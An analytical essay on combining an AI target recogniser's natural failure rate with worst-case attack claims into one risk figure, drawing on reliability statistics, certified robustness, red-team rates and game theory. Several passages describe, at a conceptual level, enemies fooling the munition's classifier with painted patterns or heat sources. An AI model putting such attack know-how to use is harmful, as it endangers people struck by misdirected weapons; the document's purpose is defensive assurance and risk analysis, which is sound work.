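# Can natural failure rates and worst-case attack claims be combined into one risk figure?

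## The two kinds of claim and the proposal to combine them

Military test organisations can check an AI component in two ways. They can run it on a random sample of the conditions it is likely to meet and count the failures, which supports a claim about ordinary use. They can also have people deliberately try to make it fail, which supports a claim about use under attack. Analysts disagree about how officials should use the two claims when deciding whether to field the component. Some would merge them into one figure for residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. Others would keep them separate and set a limit for each.

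One example is an AI target recogniser in a munition. The munition flies to an area an operator has chosen, the recogniser examines the objects in the camera's view, and the munition strikes one that the recogniser classes as a valid target. "Failure" here means striking an object that is not a valid target, such as a farm tractor or an ambulance; it does not include missing a real tank. Weapons of roughly this type exist. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists anti-radar and anti-tank systems, and a long-range anti-ship missile that can pick out particular ships from a group, all working within limits that people set beforehand. Some firms have begun to add AI to such weapons.

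### The natural failure rate

The natural failure rate, p, is the probability of failure per use when nobody is trying to cause a failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines this kind of probability as the share of inputs the model gets wrong in an endless sequence, where inputs appear with the same frequencies as in real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar measure, the probability of misclassification per random input.

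Testers have to estimate p from a finite sample. Suppose they draw n conditions independently at random, and the recogniser makes no wrong engagement in any of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make the result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, gives it for samples of more than 30 patients in which no harm appeared.

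A claim that p is below 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same number, and 4,600 for 99% confidence. Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.0016.

The arithmetic works only if the testers notice every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore treat the soundness of the test oracle, the means of judging whether an outcome was right, as a claim that needs its own evidence. Developers may also have already calibrated the system to pass, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) allows for. A recogniser that hardly ever engages anything would pass 3,000 tests without a failure, so testers would also want to know how many real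 targets it hits.

What the 3,000 tests show about p also depends on which conditions they sample. The operational profile is the mix of conditions, with their frequencies, that a system is expected to meet in use, and p is the average failure rate weighted by those frequencies. If 70% of uses take place in clear daylight, 25% at night and 5% over snow, and the recogniser fails in these conditions at rates of 0.0004, 0.0016 and 0.0064, then p is 0.001. If the same munition is used in a winter campaign, with shares of 30%, 40% and 30%, p rises to about 0.0027 with no change to the software. Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in future use to have a distribution identical, not just similar, to that of the inputs in the test record.

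Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode that one particular combination of inputs switches on. The combination never occurs in the operating history that the supplier provides. A new customer whose equipment occasionally sends it will see failures that no one could have predicted from the statistics. They add in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the combination could put the software out of action almost continually.

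An enemy who wants the munition to strike the wrong thing is in much the same position as that insider. The enemy searches for a scene that works, perhaps a paint pattern on a shed roof or a heat source on a tractor, and then repeats it, rather than drawing scenes at random from the profile. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the small input changes that mislead neural networks take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A recogniser could therefore pass three thousand random tests without a failure and still be fooled every time by a particular pattern.

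### Worst-case claims and the adversary bound

Failure under attack, q, is the probability of failure given an attack. A worst-case claim is a claim that q stays below a stated level for every attacker within a stated bound.

Brau and colleagues give the strictest version of "for every". A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x, here an image of a tractor, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Establishing this takes a proof, because testers can try only some of the altered images. One method of proof uses a number L, an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. If designers know L and how far the network scores "tractor" ahead of "tank", they can calculate a radius within which no change can close the gap. For ordinary Euclidean distance, this guaranteed radius is the lead of the top score over the next one, divided by L√2. With L = 1, a lead of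 0.71 protects the image against every change of size up to 0.5. The proof establishes that the classification is stable, not that it is correct, so a recogniser that mistakes the original tractor for a tank will make the same mistake on every image within the radius.

Researchers turn results for single images into a rate by counting the share of a test set that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way under any change of size up to ε. If that share is 70%, no attacker limited to such changes can cause errors on more than 30% of the test images, and 0.30 can serve as the level in a worst-case claim. That level is still an average over scenes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure of 90% accuracy under attack gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. An attacker who could choose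 the scene as well as the change to it would choose those samples, so the claim would have to rule out that attacker or set a higher level.

An adversary bound is the limit on an attacker's knowledge, access, resources and methods within which a worst-case claim holds. Much of the vocabulary for describing these limits comes from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025). It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge of the system, and six capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the inputs in use, and the ability to query the model and read its answers. For the munition, a bound might include an enemy who has captured and studied one example and can repaint up to a tenth of any surface on the ground, but exclude one who has tampered with the training data.

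A worst-case claim offers no protection against attacks outside its bound. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) shows that an attacker can easily get outside it, because a guarantee that uses one mathematical measure of distance can fail against changes that are small by a different measure. For example, a guarantee against faint noise spread over a whole image may not help against a bright panel on a roof. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, adds that an enemy can still use camouflage, concealment and deception without breaking into any computer. It also warns against setting the bound too wide, since attacks that need unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected systems in the field.

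A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, produces a different kind of number. If 60 of the team's 200 attempts end in a wrong engagement, the attack success rate is 0.30. That rate depends on the team's skill and time, and a better team might have reached 0.60. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe this problem for image classifiers. When a model resists a standard set of attacks, the defence may be strong or the attacks may be weak, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. They also found that comparisons between defences depend heavily on how large a change the tester permits. On one widely used set of small images, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking when the permitted size changed. A value of q therefore means little unless the bound on the attack is reported with it.

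### One figure for both

The proposal to combine needs a third quantity, the attack probability a, which is the probability that a given use takes place under deliberate attack on the system. The combined figure is then

R = (1 − a)p + aq.

The first term covers uses without an attack and the second covers uses with one. As an illustration, let p = 0.001 (the limit that 3,000 clean tests support), q = 0.30 (the level in the worst-case claim), and a = 0.05. Out of 1,000 uses, 50 are under attack and 15 of those fail. About one of the other 950 fails. The total is about 16 failures in 1,000, or R ≈ 0.016. The formula is elementary probability, but it holds only if analysts define and measure its three inputs in certain ways.

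The result depends strongly on a:

| Attack probability (a) | Natural part, (1 − a)p | Attack part, aq | Combined figure (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |
| 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.0150 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0300 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.1500 | 0.15 |

R grows more than a hundredfold from the first row to the last, although the recogniser stays the same. The two parts are equal when a is about 0.0033, or one attacked use in 300. Above that, the attack part is larger, and at a = 0.05 it makes up 94% of the total. Halving p at that point would lower R only from 0.016 to 0.0155, while halving q would lower it to about 0.0085.

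An acquisition official wants one number largely to make comparisons of this sort. Suppose a rival firm offers a recogniser with p = 0.004 and q = 0.10, which is worse in ordinary use and better under attack. The two separate claims don't rank the recognisers, but the combined figure does. At a = 0.05 the rival's figure is about 0.009, against 0.016 for the original, and the rival ranks higher for any attack probability above roughly 0.015. The same calculation shows whether the next million is better spent on snow imagery or on resistance to decoys. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, opens with a 2006 quotation in which Michael Chertoff, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, makes the general point that officials have to identify and prioritise risks, and then apply resources cost-effectively.

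Both habit and policy encourage combining the two claims. Safety engineers commonly define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how a requirement can follow from such a calculation on a railway. Analysts estimate how many people will be on the tracks over a given number of operating hours, and the requirement then sets the percentage of them that the system must recognise. An official used to such targets will look for one that also covers enemy attacks. A single sentence of US defence policy covers both adversary action and minimising "the probability and consequences of failures".

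### The three positions

The first position is that the two kinds of claim should be combined. Its supporters argue that the official must say yes or no to the weapon as a whole, and that either answer implies some weighing of ordinary failures against failures under attack. They prefer to write the weights down so that others can challenge them. If a is in doubt, they would consult intelligence analysts and estimate it as well as possible, because leaving it out of the sum does not remove the threat of attack. As a precedent outside weapons testing, *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security consistently define terrorism risk in terms of expected annual consequences, which also multiplies harm by likelihood. With the combined figure, the recogniser with a = 0.05 would pass if the official's limit for R were 0.02.

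Willis and colleagues also asked for estimators of risk that are robust to uncertainty. This leads towards the second position, which is to combine the two claims only as a bound or a range. An analyst who believes that a lies between 0.01 and 0.1 would report R as 0.004 to 0.031. This range includes the limit of 0.02, so the official learns that the decision depends on intelligence about the enemy. An analyst who can defend only an upper bound on a would report only an upper bound on R, and one with no information would set a = 1, which gives R = q = 0.30. Thomas (2016) offers some support for this middle position in *Notions of Risk*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. He holds that the exploitation of a weakness is not a random process with a measurable frequency, but he thinks it sensible to speak of relative likelihoods. For example, a mass escape from the prison next door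 makes a burglary more likely. By the same reasoning, an analyst might rank two theatres of war by the danger of attack without being able to put a number on either.

The third position is to set separate limits for p and q and accept the recogniser only if it meets both. Thomas's first point supports this, since testers can sample how often wrong engagements occur in ordinary use, while an attack happens because somebody decides on it. The two claims also answer different questions. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes asking whether any harmful input exists within a given distance from asking how probable such an input is under random disturbance, and connects the first question with security and the second with safety and reliability. Supporters add that a low value of a can hide a serious weakness in a merged figure. With limits of 0.001 for p and 0.10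 for q, the recogniser would fail on the second, whatever the estimate of the enemy's intentions. However, the official could no longer rank rival bids unless one was better on both counts, and would need another reason to choose 0.10 over 0.05 or 0.30.

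## Probability theory: what the combined figure needs to be true

The combined figure, R = (1 − a)p + aq, is an application of the law of total probability, which adds up the probability of an event over separate cases, here uses with and without an attack. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so no fact about weapons or enemies could show it to be wrong. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the same law to average the failure rate of a self-driving car over types of traffic scenario, much as p averages over daylight, night and snow. The arithmetic is the same when one of the conditions is an enemy attack.

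The errors come from the numbers put into the formula. An official with a test report, a proof and an intelligence estimate has three figures that look like p, q and a, but each may measure something slightly different from the probability in the formula.

### Matching the terms

p and q must be rates of the same event. For the munition that event is a wrong engagement, but a red team might well count any wrong answer from the recogniser as a success, including a real tank that the team hid from it. If 40 of the team's 60 successes were hidden tanks, only 20 of its 200 attempts led to a wrong engagement. The attack rate in the formula would then be 0.10 instead of 0.30, and R would be about 0.006 instead of 0.016.

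Records that lump different failures together can give even a cautious analyst more confidence than detailed records would support. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies, then calculates with the complete set of beliefs that fits them and least supports the claim. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets its target and reaches the required 95% after a long run without failure. Then the monitor fails once. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further failure-free uses restores the 95%. If the log also shows which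 kind of failure it was, no number of further failure-free uses is enough, because the same prior beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. A finite number is enough again if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure.

The terms also need the same unit, which could be an engagement, a mission or the whole life of a weapon. For a car, Zhao and colleagues accept a trip, a mission or a scenario as the unit, as long as the statistical model's assumptions hold at that level. Testers of the munition would probably measure p per engagement, while intelligence analysts are more likely to judge whether an enemy will attack the recogniser during a war. If the analysts put that at 50%, and expect such an enemy to attack it in one engagement in ten, then a per engagement is 0.05. Using 0.50 for a instead would give R = 0.15.

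Converting q from one unit to another, such as from engagements to missions, requires more information than q alone. Suppose a mission consists of five engagements, all under attack, and q is 0.30 for each. If the five outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one wrong engagement is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. If the enemy uses a single paint pattern that fools the recogniser either every time or never, that probability is 0.30.

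The cases with and without attack must not overlap, and together they must cover every use. Dummy tanks, which armies set out to mislead human pilots, can break either condition. If testers include dummies in the expected conditions, p already includes some hostile deception, and an analyst who also counts those uses in a will count them twice. If the testers exclude dummies as hostile and the red team excludes them as ordinary, nobody counts them. A written rule that classifies each kind of deception as either attack or non-attack would prevent both mistakes.

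The uses without an attack also need their own operational profile. Enemies might attack mostly in clear daylight, when painted patterns show up best, so a larger share of the other uses would be at night or in snow. At a = 0.05 the effect on p is negligible, but if half of all uses were under attack, all in daylight, p for the other half would be 0.0016 instead of 0.001.

The values a and q can depend on each other, since an enemy might attack more often where attacks work better. The formula still holds for the resulting values, but an analyst can then no longer change one and hold the other fixed.

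### Three readings of q

Even when the terms match, the meaning of R depends on where q comes from. In the formula, q is an average over the attacks that the weapon will actually meet. Suppose three-quarters of them come from soldiers with paint and nets, who succeed 5% of the time, and a quarter from specialists, who succeed 30% of the time. Then q is about 0.11 and, with a = 0.05, R is about 0.0066. This R is an ordinary estimate of the true risk, and may turn out too high or too low. Calculating it requires a record of real attacks on this recogniser or a very similar one, which a new weapon does not have.

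With a proven maximum for q, R is an upper bound provided that a is also an upper bound. R rises with a whenever q is larger than p, so a value of a that is too low can outweigh the safety margin in q. Suppose the true values are a = 0.10 and q = 0.25. The proven maximum of 0.30 for q still holds, but the true risk is about 0.026 and the analyst has reported 0.016. Combining a best guess for a with a proven maximum for q therefore gives neither an estimate nor a bound. The limit on p also matters, though less, because the 3,000 clean tests support 0.001 with only 95% confidence.

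An analyst can learn less from a red team's success rate than from either. If the team succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the best possible attacker within the same limits would succeed at least that often, apart from sampling error, so the rate is at most a lower bound on the worst case. It does not bound the average over real attacks in either direction, because real attackers may have less skill than the team or much more time. If the analyst uses this rate as q, R could be above or below the true risk. Choosing a high value of a out of caution doesn't fix this, because the analyst would be multiplying an a that is probably too high by a q that may be too low.

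Zhao and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, for which the industry favours test scenarios chosen to be hard. Testers can't work out the remaining risk from any number of these tests unless they also know how often each kind of scenario occurs in use. A simple model in the paper shows why engineers might run hard tests anyway. Suppose a car has a single fault that causes a failure in 0.1% of random scenarios, while a test designed to be hard exposes it 1% of the time. After 1,000 random tests, the chance that the fault has gone unnoticed is still 37%. After 1,000 hard tests, it is about 0.004%. The hard tests are far better at finding this fault, but their 1% failure rate is ten times the rate in use. In the model, random tests can also do better, for instance when test designers spread their effort over many types of scenario and the fault lies in a common one.

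Statisticians can correct for a deliberate choice of tests by reweighting the results, a technique known as importance sampling. To do this, they need to know how likely each test was in the trial and how likely it would be in use. For an attack on the munition, the probability in use depends on what the enemy decides to do.

### Doubt about the worst-case claim

A proven maximum applies only if the proof is correct, the deployed software is the version the proof covers, and the attacker stays within the adversary bound. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that one of these conditions does not hold at 10%, and assumes that failure under attack is then certain. The probability of failure under attack becomes 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, and R rises from 0.016 to about 0.019. The recogniser would still meet a limit of 0.02, but would exceed it if the analyst put that chance at 12%.

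Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculated probability of a rare catastrophe is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. That argument may contain a flaw in its theory, model or arithmetic.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives the rule for safety software. Suppose an expert will say only, with confidence 1 − x, that a system's failure probability is below y. In the most pessimistic case consistent with this statement, the expert assigns probability 1 − x to a failure probability of exactly y, and probability x to a system that always fails. The expected failure probability is then y(1 − x) + x, which equals x + y − xy. With x = 0.10 and y = 0.30, this is again 0.37. The expert can treat that number as the true failure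 probability and know that it is conservative.

Their main example is the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original requirement allowed the software in its main protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. At one stage, the regulators' reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the stronger figure made it safe to treat the weaker one as true. Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure. They describe the rule as very conservative, because it gives x and y equal weight and the doubt x is usually much larger than y.

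For the munition, doubt can soon contribute more to q than the proven maximum does. If better training lowered that maximum from 0.30 to 0.01, 10% doubt would still leave q at about 0.11.

Failure-free operation can quickly reduce the effect of doubt. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005, but can at first claim only 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, the claim improves to 0.00057, since a system that usually fails would not have survived them. Random tests can reduce the doubt about p in the same way, because a recogniser with a high natural failure rate would be unlikely to pass 3,000 of them. They don't reduce the doubt about q, because none of them is an attack. The analyst can lower the 10% only with evidence about the proof, the fielded software or the enemy, such as a long series of failed attempts by a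 strong red team.

Conservative methods also have limits in estimating p. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds them workable for self-driving cars within certain ranges of required reliability and prior belief, but some requirements are so strict that failure-free testing alone would take infeasibly long. In the example with 50 demands, the expert can never claim less than 0.0005, however long the system runs without a failure. The expert can avoid this limit by giving some probability to the software having no faults at all. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues reserve this approach for software simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A neural network that recognises tanks is a poor candidate for this. Salako and Muhammad assume that a classifier has some minimum error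 rate, and cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors.

Analysts also have to justify the 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule is that the doubt about a conclusion is no greater than the sum of the doubts about its supporting claims. Four supporting claims with 2.5% doubt each would account for the 10%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to part of an argument that an AI system is unable to help cyber attackers. For 95% confidence in that part, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They expected this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about uncertain future outcomes. Whether an enemy will stay within the adversary bound is such a judgement.

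Some engineers doubt that numbers of this kind mean much. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments, which found that every one could give implausible results. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, see no plausible justification for relying on such methods in safety engineering without strong evidence that their output is trustworthy. These criticisms are a good reason not to attach much importance to the exact figure of 0.37, but they don't justify leaving the doubt out, which has the same effect as setting it to zero. An analyst who cannot defend 10% could report that R rises from 0.016 to 0.023 as the doubt goes from zero to 20%.

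### What the average hides

R is an average, and very different campaigns can have the same average. The table shows three versions of a campaign with 1,000 engagements, all with p = 0.001, q = 0.30 and a = 0.05.

| How attacks occur | Average failures | Usual result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each engagement has its own 5% chance of attack | 16 | 12 to 20 failures, in about three campaigns out of four | More than 25 failures in about 1% of campaigns |
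| A 5% chance of one attack on the whole fleet, with separate outcomes for each munition | 16 | About 1 failure, in 95% of campaigns | About 300 failures in 5% of campaigns |
| A 5% chance of one attack on the whole fleet, with a pattern that works every time or never | 16 | About 1 failure, in 98.5% of campaigns | 1,000 failures in 1.5% of campaigns |

People tend to think of the first row when they hear of a 1.6% failure rate. The other two rows may be more realistic for a deliberate attack on software, because every munition of the type carries the same trained network. A pattern that fools one will probably fool the rest, and an enemy who has found it can paint it on every roof.

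Natural failures can cluster too, for example when snow covers the whole theatre. Salako and Muhammad regard independence between successive uses of a classifier as an approximation at best. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests whose outcomes may depend on one another. But at the snow rate of 0.0064, a campaign fought entirely in snow would bring about 6 wrong engagements in 1,000, compared with 300 for a shared attack.

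Clustering improves some measures of risk and worsens others. Over 100 engagements, the chance of having no wrong engagement is about 20% if attacks are independent and about 86% if the whole fleet shares one attack or none. An official who wants to avoid any incident would therefore prefer the shared case, while one who fears a massacre would prefer the independent case. Bishop and colleagues warn of a related problem with conservative bounds. If y* is a safe figure for the probability of failure on one random demand, (1 − y*)ᵐ is not in general the right figure for surviving m demands, because the two questions have different most pessimistic beliefs. An analyst who wants a cautious figure for a whole campaign has to calculate it separately.

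A good field record may be weak evidence about the risk of a shared attack. If each campaign has a 5% chance of attack, there is a 60% chance that ten in a row will pass without one. The munition would then have made about ten wrong engagements in 10,000, as expected from the tests of p, but the risk in the eleventh campaign would be unchanged. For a fleet with shared software, an official would learn more from a statement such as "a 5% chance of about 300 wrong engagements, otherwise about one" than from R alone.

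### A reactor with both kinds of failure

Engineers have worked out a combination of this kind for chemical plants, called layer-of-protection analysis, which is widely used to decide how reliable a safety device must be. They estimate how often per year something starts to go wrong, multiply this by the failure probability of each existing safeguard, and compare the resulting expected number of accidents per year with a target. If the number is too high, they add a device and calculate how rarely it must fail. The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

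Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, added cyber attacks to the method. An attack undermines the assumption of independence, because an intruder who takes over a plant's control system can use its data link to reach the safety device. In their model, an attack can therefore disable the device directly or through the control system. They add the probabilities of the two routes and subtract the overlap, as in x + y − xy. They then combine attack failures with physical ones to get an upper limit on how often the device may fail for physical reasons, given the probabilities of a successful attack.

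They tested the method on a simulated reactor with a real industrial control system at Qatar University. The accident was an overflow of the reactor vessel, and the target was no more than one expected overflow in a million years. When they ignored attacks, the device could fail on up to one demand in 113 and still meet the target. When they assumed a 0.3% probability of a successful direct attack and about 4.3% for an attack through an already compromised control system, the limit tightened to one in 500. A design change then cut the second probability to 3% but raised the first to 0.4%. This made the requirement stricter than one in 640, so a device that failed on one demand in 600 no longer met it. With a direct attack probability above about 0.7%, no device could have met the target, however reliable its parts. Engineers who assessed physical failures and attacks separately would have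 missed these interactions.

The derivation by Tantawy and colleagues meets the conditions on event, unit and overlap. They count one event, the overflow, keep frequencies per year separate from probabilities per demand until they multiply them, and subtract the cases in which both kinds of failure occur. They also avoid assuming that attacks arrive at random times, since the expected number of accidents is the same if attacks cluster. However, the result is an average for one plant, so it would not show that a single attack could disable the same device in fifty plants at once.

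The inputs are much weaker than the derivation. Tantawy and colleagues took their attack probabilities from their own attempts to break into the system and from a US database of software vulnerabilities. They acknowledge that such values are debatable and offer theirs as an illustration. The probabilities need to be accurate to about 0.001, because a change of that size in the probability of a direct attack moves the required reliability by about 15% when attack probabilities are low, and by about 80% near the point where no device is good enough. They used an attack frequency of one in a hundred years. They suggest that a company could estimate insiders' contribution to this frequency from the number of employees with access and their working hours, but they consider it impossible to estimate accurately how often outsiders around the world will attack.

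## Game theory: attackers who respond to the defence

An analyst can match the event, the unit and the cases correctly and still get the attack part of R wrong by averaging a and q before multiplying them. Suppose the munition flies two kinds of mission in equal numbers. Near the enemy's headquarters, the enemy attacks the recogniser in 9% of uses and succeeds half the time, so a = 0.09 and q = 0.5. In open country, a = 0.01 and q = 0.1. The average a is 0.05 and the average q is 0.30, as in the earlier example, and their product is 0.015. But the share of uses that end in a wrong engagement under attack is the average of 0.045 and 0.001, or 0.023, so multiplying the averages misses about a third of these failures.

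The missing 0.008 is the covariance of a and q, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here each a is 0.04 from its average and the matching q is 0.2 from its average in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. If the enemy attacked mostly where attacks are less likely to succeed, the covariance would be −0.008 and the true value would be only 0.007.

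The formula for R still holds, because its q is an average over the attacks that take place. Nine attacks in ten happen near the headquarters, so q is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and 0.05 × 0.46 = 0.023. A red team that splits its attempts equally between the two kinds of mission would report 0.30. Since enemies tend to attack where attacks work, the simple product is more likely to be too low than too high.

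Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a formula that US analysts used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss, so aq is threat times vulnerability. Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. He also argued that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together, that an agency cannot use the scores to decide how best to divide its defences, and that the three inputs are subjective and ambiguous. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also rejected multiplying the three factors to calculate terrorism risk.

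The munition illustrates the problems of adding risks and dividing defences. Suppose the enemy knows two methods, a painted pattern that works 30% of the time and a heat source that works 25% of the time, and always uses the better one. Cutting the heat source's success rate to 10% leaves q at 0.30, because the enemy was already using the pattern. Cutting the pattern's success rate to 10% lowers q only to 0.25, because the enemy switches to the heat source. Both fixes together lower q to 0.10. The fixes therefore reduce q by zero and 0.05 separately, but by 0.20 together. An official who scored them one at a time would reject the heat-source fix.

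Military analysts still multiply in this way. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, describes a score called expected mission loss, in which a 10% chance of losing half of a system's capability counts as 5%. He focuses on the chance that a cyber attack succeeds once an adversary has decided on it, and leaves predicting that decision to intelligence experts. This division of labour is sensible, but neither group would notice the covariance if each reported only an average over all missions.

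### The case for estimating an attack probability

Ezell and colleagues defended attack probabilities partly in reply to a National Research Council committee that had criticised the US government's assessment of bioterrorism risk. They regard a probability as a degree of belief, so an analyst who sets a at 0.05 is describing their own knowledge, and can do this for an enemy's decision as well as for an earthquake. They see "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems in this respect, because all probabilities are conditional on current knowledge. They call expected loss a useful first-order indicator, which an agency can use as a baseline for estimating the benefit of a countermeasure.

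One objection they consider is that intelligence about terrorists is too uncertain and incomplete to support a number. They reply that governments already rely on such intelligence at the highest levels, usually expressed in words, and that words can hide disagreement. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". State Department staff took this to mean a chance well below 50%, but Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had meant 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

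Ezell and colleagues concede that absolute probabilities of attack are very difficult to get from experts. Like Thomas, they have more confidence in comparisons, such as whether a "dirty bomb" made from hospital material is more likely than an improvised nuclear device. Such comparisons can rank attacks by likelihood, but calculating R requires a numerical value for a.

The other objection is that terrorists watch the defences and change their plans. Ezell and colleagues would estimate the probabilities for present defences and known intentions, then re-estimate them after any new defence. They acknowledge that it is next to impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a defence or changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing decision makers the revised risk alongside the original one.

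For the munition, this would mean estimating a and q once for the present recogniser and again for an improved version. Probability theory allows this, but the practical difficulty is predicting how an adaptive attacker, one who chooses whether, where and how to attack based on the defence, will respond to the improvement.

### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed the claim that there is no fundamental difference. Some of their examples involve an attacker who learns the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The attacker chooses the middle one, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely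 have no chance of happening.

A defender's estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who is unsure what will work may choose the attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then be as accurate as an expert one, because the attacker would follow either.

Both examples require the attacker to know the estimates. A military would normally keep those secret, but its purchases are harder to hide. An enemy who learns that a force is buying thousands of training images of painted roofs could guess which attack its analysts fear.

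In another example from Brown and Cox, the attacker doesn't need a leak, but waits until the chance of success on a given day reaches some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, so the probability of success given an attack depends on the attacker's patience, which does not appear in the formula. For the munition, suppose the chance of success varies evenly between zero and 60% with the light and the weather, and the enemy has material for 50 attacks during 1,000 engagements. An enemy who attacks without waiting succeeds 30% of the time and causes about 15 wrong engagements. An enemy who waits for a chance of at least 50% succeeds about 55% of the time and causes 27 or 28 wrong engagements. R rises from 0.016 to about 0.028, although the recogniser and a stay the same.

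In the article's main example, an attacker who does research wants only to succeed and can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without defences, a successful attack of either kind would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect B heavily.

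Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Heavy protection of B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Light protection of both saves an expected 0.6 × 800,000 lives when the attacker uses B, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 when the attacker uses A, or 576,000 in total. Heavy protection of B, which the standard analysis recommends, therefore saves 36,000 fewer expected lives, even though the analysis's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct.

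The same figures give the expected deaths for other levels of research. The last row assumes, as Brown and Cox do, that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Expected deaths if the defender protects B heavily | Expected deaths if the defender protects both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
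| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies cannot calculate a single correct attack probability, because the chance that the attacker chooses A could be zero, 0.4 or 0.3. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the possibilities the defender cannot rule out. Here that defence is light protection of both targets. If the attacker could in fact find out nothing, this choice would be a mistake that loses 60,000 lives.

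In the last row, the attacker sometimes discovers that neither plan will work and gives up, so the probability of an attack, a, falls from 1 to 0.72. Brown and Cox describe this case as the one with the lowest risk for that reason. However, every attack that goes ahead now succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack is also 0.72, compared with 0.60 for an attacker who can find out nothing. An analyst who saw only the fall in a would wrongly think that the danger had decreased.

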